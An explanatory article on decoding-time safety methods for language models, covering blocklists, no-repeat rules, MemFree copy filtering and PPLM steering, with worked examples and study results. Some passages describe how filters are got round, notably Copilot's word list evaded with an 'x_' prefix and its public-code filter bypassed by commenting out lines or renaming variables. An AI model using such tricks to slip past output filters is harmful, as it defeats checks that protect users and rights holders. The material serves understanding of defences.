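# Decoding-time safety methods for language models: n-gram blocking, PPLM, FUDGE and DExperts compared

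## What does it mean to steer a language model while it writes?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. To generate text, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeated process is called decoding. Decoding-time safety methods change this process to keep insults, threats and other toxic language out of the result, without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

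The simplest such method is a blocklist, a list of words or n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) that the model may not produce. The other three are more elaborate. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which uses a small classifier to push the model's internal state towards the wanted kind of text. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to predict from an unfinished text whether the finished one will have a given property. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steers a model using the difference between the predictions of two others, one trained on toxic comments and one on harmless comments. The property being controlled, such as being non-toxic, is called the attribute, and the model being steered is called the base model.

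### From logits to words

At each step the base model reads the prefix, which is the prompt plus everything generated so far. Because the model conditions on its own earlier output, one bad sampled token can affect all the text that follows (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

The model's direct output is a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

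$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the prefix is "The new neighbour is a" and only four tokens can follow: "friendly", "quiet", "total" and an insult, with logits 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 10, gives probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 5 to all four leaves the probabilities unchanged, while adding 0.69 to one doubles that token's probability relative to the others. A logit of minus infinity gives a probability of exactly zero.

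The software still has to choose a token. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, works badly for open-ended text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) generated 5,000 passages with OpenAI's GPT-2 Large and found that about 74 percent of the greedy ones ended in a loop, with the same phrase three or more times in a row. Drawing tokens at random from the full distribution got rid of nearly all the loops, but the text was often incoherent. They blamed the incoherence on the "unreliable tail", the tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together probable enough that the software picks one fairly often.

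Truncation therefore cuts off the tail of unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, the neighbour is "friendly" with probability 4/7 or "quiet" with probability 3/7. But some prefixes allow hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one or two, so a fixed k doesn't suit them all. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, instead keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the size of the set varies with the prefix. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson and Koller, 2023) later proved that cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a non-zero probability in the true distribution of language. Software can also divide all the logits by a number called the temperature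 before the softmax; a value below 1 favours the tokens that were already likely.

None of this is a safety measure. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 would keep the first three words of the example and drop the insult, but only because the insult is the least likely of the four. If it were the most likely, the same rule would keep it. The calculations with this example use all four words, without truncation.

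### The shared aim

Write $x$ for a complete text and $a$ for the attribute. An unsteered model samples from $p(x)$. What one would like is to sample from $p(x \mid a)$, the distribution of texts the base model would write, restricted to those that have the attribute. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

where the sign in the middle means "proportional to". Dathathri and colleagues start from this formula, and its appeal is that it splits the job in two. The base model already supplies $p(x)$. The missing part, $p(a \mid x)$, is a classification problem: how likely is it that this text is non-toxic? A classifier for that can be far smaller than the language model.

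Since the model writes one token at a time, the rule has to work one token at a time as well. Yang and Klein write it as

$$p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1}, a) \propto p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\; p(a \mid x_{1:i})$$

The first factor on the right is the base model's ordinary next-token probability. The second is the probability that the finished text will have the attribute if we add the candidate token to the prefix and let the base model write the rest. In reinforcement learning, this kind of quantity is called a value function.

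In the neighbour example, suppose the chance that the finished sentence is non-toxic is 0.98 after "friendly", 0.95 after "quiet", 0.30 after "total" and 0.02 after the insult. Multiplying each by the base probability gives 0.392, 0.285, 0.060 and 0.002. These add up to 0.739, so 73.9 percent of sentences would be non-toxic without steering. Under Bayes' rule, the software would divide each product by 0.739 and draw the next word from the result. The word "total" is difficult to handle because it is harmless in itself but usually leads to an insult.

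The example gives the four chances, but nobody can calculate such chances exactly for a real model. As Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) explain in *TRACE Back from the Future*, the value function is a sum over every possible continuation, each weighted by its probability, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token continuation can take about 10⁹⁴ forms. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) describes the exact procedure (listing all continuations, removing the offending ones and rescaling the probabilities of the rest) as simple but impractical.

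Rejection sampling is an exact method that avoids the sum, provided that a reliable judge of finished texts exists. The base model completes the sentence. If the result is toxic, the software discards it and tries again. Yang and Klein warn that this may be highly inefficient, which is clearly right for rare attributes. If one text in a thousand qualifies, the software generates an average of a thousand drafts for each one it keeps, compared with about 1.35 for the neighbour example. The case for steering token by token is therefore weaker for mild toxicity from ordinary prompts than for attributes such as rhyme and metre, which Yang and Klein also tried to control. It is stronger when readers see each word as the model produces it, because they would already have seen any discarded draft.

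### Where the four methods act

A blocklist limits which tokens the model can choose. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested a version that splits each banned word into its tokens and sets the next token's logit to minus infinity whenever that token would complete a banned word. The classifier in the Bayes formula is then a yes-or-no check for whether the tokens spell a banned word.

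PPLM changes the model's internal state. GPT-2 and its successors are transformers, neural networks that store vectors called keys and values for every earlier token and use them to compute the next logits. PPLM shifts these vectors in the direction that raises the score of an attribute model, a classifier or word list that estimates whether the text has the desired attribute. The base model then computes new logits from the shifted vectors.

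FUDGE and DExperts adjust the model's output and leave its internal activations unchanged. FUDGE multiplies the probability of each candidate token by a trained classifier's estimate of the value function. DExperts runs two additional language models, an expert and an anti-expert, on the same prefix. It subtracts the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplies the difference by a steering strength α, and adds the result to the base model's logits.

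Three of the four fit one formula, which *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses to describe current methods of this family:

$$p_{\text{steered}}(v) \propto p_{\text{base}}(v)\; e^{\,w\, r(v)}$$

Here $r$ is a reward for choosing token $v$ after the current prefix, and $w$ sets how much the reward counts. In FUDGE, $r$ is the logarithm of the classifier's estimate and $w$ is 1. In DExperts, $r$ is the logarithm of the expert's probability for the token divided by the anti-expert's, and $w$ is α. For a blocklist, $r$ is zero for permitted tokens and minus infinity for banned ones. PPLM does not fit this formula because it changes hidden states, and that change passes through the rest of the network before it reaches the probabilities, so its effect on any particular token can't be read off in advance. Both kinds of intervention are still in use. *A Survey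 on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that decoding-time methods typically modify hidden states or logits.

### Why researchers wanted this around 2020

The language models available to researchers in 2020 were mostly raw pretrained ones, trained to predict web text and little else. Instruction tuning, the further training on requests and suitable responses that turns such a model into an assistant, was not yet standard. A raw model continues a text as the web might, sometimes rudely. Gehman and colleagues ran a toxicity classifier over GPT-2's training documents and found that 4.3 percent scored as toxic. At least 40,000 of the documents had been shared on a single Reddit forum that Reddit later quarantined.

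The usual remedy is to train the model further on cleaner text. Dathathri and colleagues objected to the cost of doing this for each new attribute. Liu and colleagues added that most researchers could no longer afford it for models with 175 billion parameters or more. Outsiders did not even have the weights of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, only an interface that returned text and some of the token probabilities. A method that didn't change the weights was therefore attractive whether or not it was the best way to make text safe.

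### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues also built the test that much of the later comparison uses. They took sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored each for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. They then picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, 100,000 in all, and cut each in half, using the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts were toxic when scored on their own (0.5 or more), and about 77,000 were not.

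For each prompt the model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens, using nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, and Perspective scores each continuation. Two summary figures come out of this:

- **Expected maximum toxicity** is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. It describes how bad the worst case tends to be.
- **Toxicity probability** is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

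On the non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. GPT-3, which is far larger, did no better, at 0.52 and 0.50. A model trained partly on Wikipedia and set to write in its style still reached 0.44. Some innocuous prompts led every model to produce toxic text, often prompts that ended with an opening quotation mark or words like "full of".

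The figure of 0.48 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, not the share of GPT-2's output that is toxic. If every continuation had the same independent chance of being toxic, a chance of 2.6 percent would be enough to produce it, since $1 - 0.974^{25}$ is about 0.48. Prompts differ, so the true average is somewhat higher. The measure can also stay high after a large improvement. Without steering, the neighbour prompt would almost certainly yield at least one toxic sentence in 25, and a method that raised its non-toxic share from 73.9 to 95 percent would still leave a 72 percent chance of one.

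The "non-toxic" prompts are also unrepresentative of everyday writing. Each prompt is the opening half of a sentence. Half of the 100,000 full sentences scored as toxic, but only 22,000 of the prompts did, so more than a third of the non-toxic prompts come from toxic sentences. A model that predicts web text well should continue some of these prompts with toxic text. The dataset is therefore a good stress test, but it can't reliably show how often an ordinary user would encounter abuse.

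Perspective's known biases also affect all of these numbers. Gehman and colleagues read its score as a probability of toxicity, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the score doesn't correspond to any real-world quantity. Researchers can rerun the test in its original form only until December 31, 2026, when the service ends, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

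### Perplexity and Dist-n

A model that wrote nothing but "the the the" would have an excellent toxicity score, so papers on steering also report how fluent and how varied the text is. The usual stand-in for fluency is perplexity. A second language model reads the generated text and assigns a probability to each of its $n$ tokens, and

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

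A perplexity of 25 means that the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 25 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better only up to a point, although papers generally treat it as always better. In the experiments of Holtzman and colleagues, human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while repetitive greedy output had a perplexity of 1.50. They argue that the target should be the human value. Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL and Yang and Klein used the original GPT, so their figures are not comparable. Gehman and colleagues instead use perplexity to measure how well a detoxified model predicts existing web text. That figure can stay almost unchanged while the model's own output gets worse.

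The common measure of variety is Dist-n, which comes from *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015). Li, Galley and colleagues wanted to stop chatbots from answering "I don't know" to everything, so they counted the distinct n-grams in the output and divided by the total number of words. Twenty-five copies of "I don't know" contain 75 words but only three different ones, which gives a Dist-1 of 0.04. Liu and colleagues calculate Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 over the 25 continuations of each prompt. Words picked at random from a dictionary would score close to 1, so a high Dist-n is a good sign only if the perplexity is also reasonable.

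## What can banning words and n-grams prevent?

A ban can guarantee that an exact sequence of tokens never appears in the output. But people usually want to block something broader, such as an insult, which has many spellings, or a copied page, which is still a copy with a word changed in every line. How well a ban works therefore depends mostly on how closely the listed sequences match what people want to block.

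### The banning rule

The rule that Gehman and colleagues used for banned words works for any sequence of tokens $b_1 b_2 \dots b_m$. Whenever the prefix ends in $b_1 \dots b_{m-1}$, the software sets the logit of $b_m$ to minus infinity. A single-token banned word has no earlier tokens to match, so the software blocks it at every step.

The softmax then rescales the remaining probabilities, as it does after truncation. If $M$ is the set of tokens blocked at this step, each permitted token $v$ gets

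$$p_{\text{ban}}(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1 - \sum_{u \in M} p(u)}$$

Gehman and colleagues took their banned words from a public list whose full title is "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words".

The rule holds even when the ban is severe. In *Gatsby without the 'E'*, Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite *The Great Gatsby* without the letter e, partly by banning every token that contains one. No words in the rewritten versions have an e, compared with 37.5 percent in the original. The best version, produced by Meta's Llama 3 and then run through a grammar checker, had about as few grammar mistakes as the original. But its meaning drifted. For example, the narrator's father gives him some advice in the novel's first sentence, while in the rewrite his dad habitually passes on wisdom.

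Banning words and n-grams serves three purposes. Blocklists keep out offensive words. No-repeat rules ban any n-gram already in the text, which stops loops but is unrelated to safety. A ban on n-grams from the training data stops a model from reproducing documents it has memorised, some of which contain private or copyrighted material.

### Masking a word is not conditioning on the finished text

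Take the neighbour example again and ban the insult. The other three words had a total probability of 0.90, so each one grows by a ninth: "friendly" goes to 0.444, "quiet" to 0.333 and "total" to 0.222. If the insults that tend to follow "total" are not on the list, the share of sentences that end non-toxic is

$$0.444 \times 0.98 + 0.333 \times 0.95 + 0.222 \times 0.30 = 0.819$$

That is better than the 73.9 percent without steering, but nearly one sentence in five is still toxic. The ban has also made "total", now the riskiest word available, more likely. Applying Bayes' rule would have cut the word's probability from 0.20 to 0.081, because the rule accounts for how often the word leads to a toxic sentence.

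A longer list would not fix this. Suppose the list covers every insult and the only harmless word after "total" is "stranger", with a probability of 0.30. No sentence is then toxic, but the model has to follow "total" with "stranger" every time, so "total stranger" appears in 22.2 percent of sentences, compared with 6 percent from the unsteered model. If the software instead let the model finish each sentence and discarded the toxic ones, the figure would be 8.1 percent.

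The gap comes from rescaling at every step. Write $Z_i$ for the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $i$. A text $x$ that survives the ban then has the probability

$$p_{\text{ban}}(x) = \frac{p(x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n}$$

For "total stranger" this is 0.06 / (0.9 × 0.3) = 0.222. Conditioning on the finished text also divides $p(x)$, but by the same number for every text. Under a ban, the divisor is smallest for texts where banned words were likely along the way, so the ban promotes those texts most. Some of them can be very strange. If the banned token had a probability of 0.99, all the other tokens together had 0.01, and rescaling multiplies the probability of each of these poor alternatives by 100.

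### What a word list misses and what it wrongly blocks

One of those alternatives is often the same word spelled differently. One GPT-3 output that Gehman and colleagues print contains "a$$hole", although no filter was pushing the model towards that spelling. The model had presumably learned it from web text. Banning the standard spelling makes the variant more likely, because of the rescaling. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) mentions a machine-translation benchmark in which model outputs got around bans in the same way, with small spelling changes or closely related word forms.

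A single spelling can correspond to several token sequences. GPT-2's vocabulary has different tokens for a word depending on whether it follows a space or starts with a capital letter, and the model can also build the word from smaller pieces, down to single letters. A filter that stores only one token sequence per word will miss the others. The e-less *Gatsby* avoids this problem by banning every token that contains an e, since the model can't spell an e without one. The same method can't rule out a longer string, which the model can split across two tokens.

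Word bans also miss abuse that uses no bad words. Gehman and colleagues also tried a softer word-level method, which raises the logits of tokens associated with non-toxic documents instead of banning anything. One of the resulting continuations contained the words "time for both of them to be stabbed!" Each of those words is ordinary, so it is not surprising that their word filter lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43. Filtering the training data by word list had been no more thorough. OpenAI had used a list of "bad" words and a list of excluded Reddit forums when it collected GPT-2's training text, but the share of toxic documents was still twice that in an open replica of the collection.

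Word lists also block plenty of harmless text. The best-documented commercial case is GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code. According to NYU's *Banned*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt found that Copilot came with a list of 1,170 words, stored as hashes (scrambled codes that don't directly reveal the words). Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Copilot applied it to both the programmer's input and the model's output. This filtered text outside the model rather than masking its logits, but both methods can block harmless text because they match words regardless of context.

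Programmers ran into Copilot's word list in ordinary work. In the GitHub forum thread *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, one explains that age and gender are standard, apolitical data categories in the fashion industry. Another suggests putting "x_" in front of the word or inventing code words. If that works for "gender", it presumably works for a slur too, in which case the list mainly hindered people who weren't trying to get around it.

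### Waiting for the whole phrase

Some of the damage from bans is avoidable. A crude but common way to ban a word is to give one of its tokens a large negative bias. If the vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the word by its first token also bans every other word that starts with the token "cat", as Paech and colleagues point out. The completion rule described above avoids this by blocking only "atonic", and only directly after "cat". By then, however, "cat" is already in the text, and the model has to continue from it in some other way.

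The Antislop sampler of Paech and colleagues lets the model finish the phrase and then goes back. They built it to remove clichés, not insults. In fiction by Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, the name "Elara" appears about 85,000 times as often as in human writing. The sampler works as follows:

1. It records each token together with the probabilities from which the software drew it, and after every token it checks whether the text now contains a banned pattern.
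2. If so, it deletes everything back to the pattern's first token and multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, where $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1.
3. It draws again, considering only tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely one's. This cutoff, known as min-p, keeps out tokens that would make no sense.
4. If the same token comes up again, it lets the phrase stand, to avoid an endless loop.

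At $s = 1$ the factor is one in ten billion, which effectively bans the phrase. Lower values let a phrase through when nothing else fits. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving while "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "Mural", 0.0005. With $s = 0.2$, the sampler reduces "tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely as "tapestry", below the cutoff of a tenth, so "tapestry" stays.

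Going back to the start of the phrase also removes much of the distortion in the neighbour example. Suppose the list contains the original insult and every phrase made of "total" and an insult that can follow it. When the model writes one of those phrases, a sampler at full strength returns to the point before "total" and picks a different word. "Total stranger" then appears in 6.7 percent of sentences, compared with 22.2 percent under the mask and 8.1 percent under exact conditioning. This works only because the listed phrases begin with "total", since with a list of single insults the sampler would go back one word and produce the same result as the mask.

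In their main test, Paech and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B write 1,000 pieces of fiction under each condition, and GPT-5 graded the writing. The sampler removed every banned pattern, and its text scored slightly higher than the unmodified model's 67.8 out of 100. With 8,000 patterns on the list, banning each pattern's first token instead lowered the score to 28 and left the text full of repetition and misspellings. But the sampler's rewriting cut throughput by 69 to 96 percent.

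The comparison is weaker evidence against bans in general than it appears, because banning 8,000 patterns by their first tokens blocks many common word beginnings. The completion rule would not do that, but Paech and colleagues did not test it. They also left tests on toxic text to future work. The soft setting would be a liability there. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler suppressed about 90 percent of the listed phrases in ordinary writing but allowed them freely when the prompt asked for them. This suits a writer who wants to use a listed phrase, but it would also let a user get a slur by asking for one. A safety filter would therefore need the full ban, despite the awkward sentences it produces.

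### No-repeat rules

A no-repeat rule needs no list, since the text itself supplies the banned sequences. With the prefix $x_1 \dots x_{i-1}$ and a chosen length $n$, the set of tokens blocked at step $i$ is

$$M_i = \{\, x_{j+n-1} \;:\; x_j \dots x_{j+n-2} = x_{i-n+1} \dots x_{i-1},\ \ 1 \le j \le i-n \,\}$$

N-gram blocking finds every earlier place where the last $n-1$ tokens occurred and blocks the token that came next. If $n = 3$ and the text so far is "the cat sat on the cat", the rule blocks "sat". It would break the loops that Holtzman and colleagues saw in greedy decoding, but it would also stop an article from naming New York City twice if each word is one token.

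Researchers still use the rule in 2026, with mixed results. In *Rethinking the Roles of Diffusion and Decoding*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer a ban on repeated 4-grams as an option for a model that plans a document in blocks and then writes all the blocks at once. At equal word variety, the ban improved perplexity slightly, from 19.4 to 19.0, and it adds little computation.

Repetition is harder to fix in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, studied these models after pruning, which means setting many of the weights to zero to make a model cheaper to run. Pruned models often reached the right answer and then repeated themselves until they hit the token limit. In one 14-billion-parameter model with 60 percent of its weights removed, a no-repeat rule raised the share of competition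 maths problems on which the model finished within the limit from 39 to 70 percent. Accuracy on those problems went from 26.7 to 25.0 percent, a change well within the noise. On an easier set of maths problems, accuracy rose from 67.6 to 71.6 percent.

On programming problems, the rule lowered the same model's accuracy from 62.4 to 46.6 percent when half the weights had been removed, although the model finished more often. The rule probably interferes because programs legitimately repeat themselves, and a model that has drafted a solution in its working has to write much of it again as the answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that blocking repeated 8-grams was much more harmful than blocking 32-grams, particularly in the more heavily pruned models. Blocking 32-grams still catches loops, which eventually repeat a sequence that long, but it interferes less with correct work, which repeats 32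 tokens in a row less often than it repeats eight.

### Blocking copied training text

Language models memorise some of their training data and can reproduce it when given the right prompt. GPT-2, for instance, could reproduce the personal details of people in its training text. One defence is to compare each finished output with the training data and regenerate any output that matches. When the model assigns a memorised passage very high probability, however, the retries produce the same passage. An output that starts with copied text and then diverges from the source also passes the check, because the output as a whole matches nothing in the training data.

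In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) check for copied text inside the decoding loop. Their method, MemFree decoding, sets a candidate token's logit to minus infinity if the token would complete an n-gram that occurs in the training data. They chose $n = 10$ because a shorter length would block too many common phrases and a longer one would let short copied passages through. Even at 10, the method blocks some common phrases, such as "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog".

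The practical obstacle is the size of the list. Ippolito and colleagues ran their experiments with the Pile, a training set of about 800 gigabytes. They stored its 10-grams in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that always recognises an item it holds but sometimes wrongly reports one it doesn't, in this case about 1 percent of the time. They kept only the 10-grams that occurred at least ten times, because models mostly memorise text they have seen repeatedly. The resulting filter takes up 1.6 gigabytes, whereas storing every 10-gram would have taken 40.5 gigabytes.

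One test of MemFree prompted GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with the openings of documents from its own training data. Without protection, the model continued more than 12,000 of them word for word. With MemFree, it did so for four, all passages too rare to be in the filter. MemFree had to change fewer than five tokens in most 50-token continuations.

Changing one token in every ten is enough to avoid any ten-token match with the source, but any reader would still recognise the passage. GPT-Neo's output got past the filter with misspellings, different spacing or punctuation, and "&" in place of "and", though no one had prompted the model to evade anything. When the filter removed the most likely token, the next most likely was often a trivial variant of it, just as banning a swear word makes its respellings more likely. To count such near-copies, Ippolito and colleagues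 used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of words two texts share, and set the threshold at 0.75. Even without a filter, there were up to twice as many memorised passages by this looser definition as by exact matching. MemFree made the continuations less similar to their sources, but their average score was still around 0.6.

Users can also produce near-copies deliberately. GitHub gave Copilot's users an option to block suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code. With the option on, Copilot did not complete a function from the video game *Quake* that computes an inverse square root. But it wrote out the whole function when Ippolito and colleagues put a comment mark in front of each line, and again when they translated the variable names into French. In a similar test with English text, a later version of GPT-3 was given the openings of 42 open-source licences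 and closely reproduced 30 of them. It reproduced 25 when the prompt was all in lower case and 13 when it was all in capitals. A filter that looks for exact matches, including capitalisation, would miss the altered versions.

MemFree also blocks some legitimate text. Ippolito and colleagues checked how many of the correct answers to standard language tasks contain a blocked 10-gram. For summaries of US legislation, 89 percent did, although only 3 percent of the individual 10-grams were blocked, among them the long official names of Acts of Congress. The filter has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, so a text of a few hundred tokens will usually contain a blocked 10-gram by chance. On one Russian task, 43 percent of all 10-grams were blocked. GPT-Neo's vocabulary was designed around English and splits a Russian word into many tokens, so ten tokens may be no more than a common phrase.

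Later work on copyright uses MemFree mainly as a baseline, with shorter n-grams. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) sets $n$ to 6 and warns that a lower value blocks more copying but makes the text worse. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) tries values from 3 to 10. It searches a reference collection for the most relevant passage and bans only that passage's n-grams, which avoids storing the whole training set. Neither the shorter n-grams nor the search deals with rewording, and *SCOPE* (2025) notes that paraphrases and minor edits can still get past the filter.

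This is a serious gap for copyright, because a text can pass a 10-gram filter at every step and still infringe. American courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, as *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains, so infringement doesn't require an exact match. Models can sometimes produce near-verbatim copies of works that nobody has managed to extract word for word.

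## How does PPLM steer with a classifier's gradients?

PPLM steers using a score for the text as a whole, whereas a blocklist reacts to particular tokens regardless of the surrounding text. A small attribute model computes this score from the base model's internal state, so PPLM can calculate how to change that state to raise the score.

### One generation step

Write $H_t$ for all the keys and values that the base model has stored by step $t$, in every layer. As long as the weights stay fixed, earlier text can influence later tokens only through $H_t$, which is why Dathathri and colleagues change it and nothing else. To produce one token, the software does the following:

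1. It runs the base model forward to get the probabilities of the next token.
2. It computes the attribute score, $\log p(a \mid x)$.
3. It works backwards through the network from the score to the stored keys and values. This backward pass yields the gradient, a list of how much the score would change if each stored number rose slightly. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a model's weights.
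4. It moves the keys and values a short way along the gradient, then repeats the first three steps from the new position, making 3 to 10 moves in all.
5. It runs the base model forward again with the shifted keys and values, which gives new probabilities.
6. It mixes these with the original probabilities, keeps the ten most likely tokens and draws one.

Each move in step 4 follows the rule

$$S_{\text{new}} = S + \alpha\, \frac{G}{\lVert G \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

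where $S$ is the total shift so far, which starts at zero, $G$ is the gradient of the attribute score at the shifted state $H_t + S$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The denominator is the length of the gradient raised to the power $\gamma$, computed separately for each layer. With $\gamma = 1$, the setting for sentiment and toxicity, every move has length $\alpha$, however steeply the score rises at that point. The step size and the number of moves together set the steering strength. To detoxify text, the software moves in the direction that lowers a toxicity classifier's score.

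PPLM roughly follows the Bayes formula. Taking logarithms turns the product $p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$ into a sum, so a step that raises both terms leads towards text that is likely under $p(x \mid a)$. Dathathri and colleagues took the idea from Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to such steps so that it visits each state about in proportion to its probability. PPLM adds no noise, so it moves towards high-scoring states, and its texts aren't guaranteed to follow $p(x \mid a)$.

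### Word lists and single-layer classifiers

The simplest attribute model is a list of words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ on a topic. Its score is the logarithm of their total probability as the next token:

$$\log p(a \mid x) = \log \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_{t+1}(w_i)$$

If the list for the neighbour example contained "friendly" and "quiet", their probabilities would total 0.70. The score would be the logarithm of that total, and PPLM would shift the keys and values to bring the total closer to 1. Because the shift happens inside the network, it also makes related words more likely, which adding a bonus to the listed words' logits would not do. With a list of science words and the opening "The issue focused", GPT-2 wrote "question" and "philosophers" before the first listed word, "laws".

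For attributes that are hard to capture in a word list, PPLM uses a single-layer classifier. It averages the base model's final hidden states over all the tokens and computes a weighted sum of the result. The classifier has about 1,000 parameters per attribute, compared with 345 million in the version of GPT-2 that Dathathri and colleagues steered. They trained the sentiment classifier on film reviews and the toxicity classifier on comments from a public Jigsaw competition.

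The classifier needs a next token to score, but the software hasn't drawn one yet, and a random draw would interrupt the gradient. PPLM therefore feeds the base model a blend of all possible next tokens. The blend is a probability-weighted average of the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. In the neighbour example, it would be 40 percent "friendly", 30 percent "quiet", 20 percent "total" and 10 percent insult. No real word has that embedding, so the resulting score is only an approximation.

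The score also covers just one token beyond the current text, which Dathathri and colleagues describe as a greedy approach. This matters for words like "total", which are harmless until an insult follows. The score for "The new neighbour is a total" will count against "total" only if the hidden states already contain signs of the coming insult. They may well contain them, since the model predicts the next word from those states. But the classifier may not detect them, because PPLM trains it only to label the text it has been given.

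### Why steering alone produces text that fools the classifier

The classifier was trained on hidden states that real sentences produce, so its score for any other state is close to meaningless, yet the gradient can easily lead to such states. A single-layer classifier's score is a weighted sum, so it keeps rising as the hidden states move in the direction of the weights, whether or not any sentence could produce them. The base model then turns the distorted states into nonsense that the classifier rates highly. Image recognition researchers had already found such "fooling examples", patterns that look like noise to people but that a classifier labels with great confidence.

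PPLM has two brakes against this. One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The software computes the divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, multiplies it by 0.01 and subtracts it from the attribute score before taking the gradient. The other brake, geometric-mean fusion, acts in step 6. If $p$ is the original distribution and $\tilde{p}$ the steered one, the software draws from

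$$p_{\text{final}}(v) = \frac{1}{\beta}\, \tilde{p}(v)^{\,g}\, p(v)^{\,1-g}$$

where $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $g$ is between 0.8 and 0.95. This amounts to a weighted average of the two sets of logits.

Even after fusion, a token can remain far more likely than it was under the base model. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of one in a million and nearly all the rest to one other token, and steering has made the two equally likely. With $g = 0.9$, fusion cuts the unlikely token's probability from 50 to 20 percent. With $g = 0.8$, it cuts it to 6 percent.

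So the step size has to be right as well. Dathathri and colleagues steered the opening "The potato" towards science at different strengths, with all other settings fixed. At $\alpha = 0.01$, GPT-2 wrote a readable but untrue paragraph about research on the health risks of potatoes. At 0.05 it wrote one sentence and then repeated "experiment" to the end, and at 0.1 the repetition began after a few words. The repetitive text still satisfied the attribute model, because "experiment" is on the science list. Unlikely pairings, such as potatoes and religion, needed a step size of 0.02 or 0.03, which is close to the 0.05 that made the science text repeat itself.

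Several adjustments widen the usable range. One is to stop shifting the keys and values after the first 20 tokens, which ended the repetition in the examples Dathathri and colleagues show. For word lists, they also changed only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, and took smaller steps where a listed word was unlikely to fit. The aim with a word list is for a listed word to appear at least once in the passage, not at every step.

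### What each part contributes

The attribute model can also rank finished drafts. The software writes ten, discards any that repeat themselves too much, and keeps the one the attribute model scores highest. To separate the effect of ranking from that of the gradients, Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions of the system. In the topic test, each version wrote 420 passages, spread over seven word lists and 20 openings. In the sentiment test, each wrote 90 passages from 15 openings, half meant to be very positive and half very negative. Human annotators compared the passages in pairs for topic or sentiment and rated each one's fluency from 1 to 5.

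| Version | On topic | Fluency, topic test | Right sentiment | Fluency, sentiment test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

On topics, nearly all of the improvement came from the gradients. Reranking helped little because it can only choose among the passages GPT-2 generates, and few passages that begin "In summary" are about religion. On sentiment, reranking alone worked as well as steering alone and didn't make the text worse, but combining the two worked far better than either.

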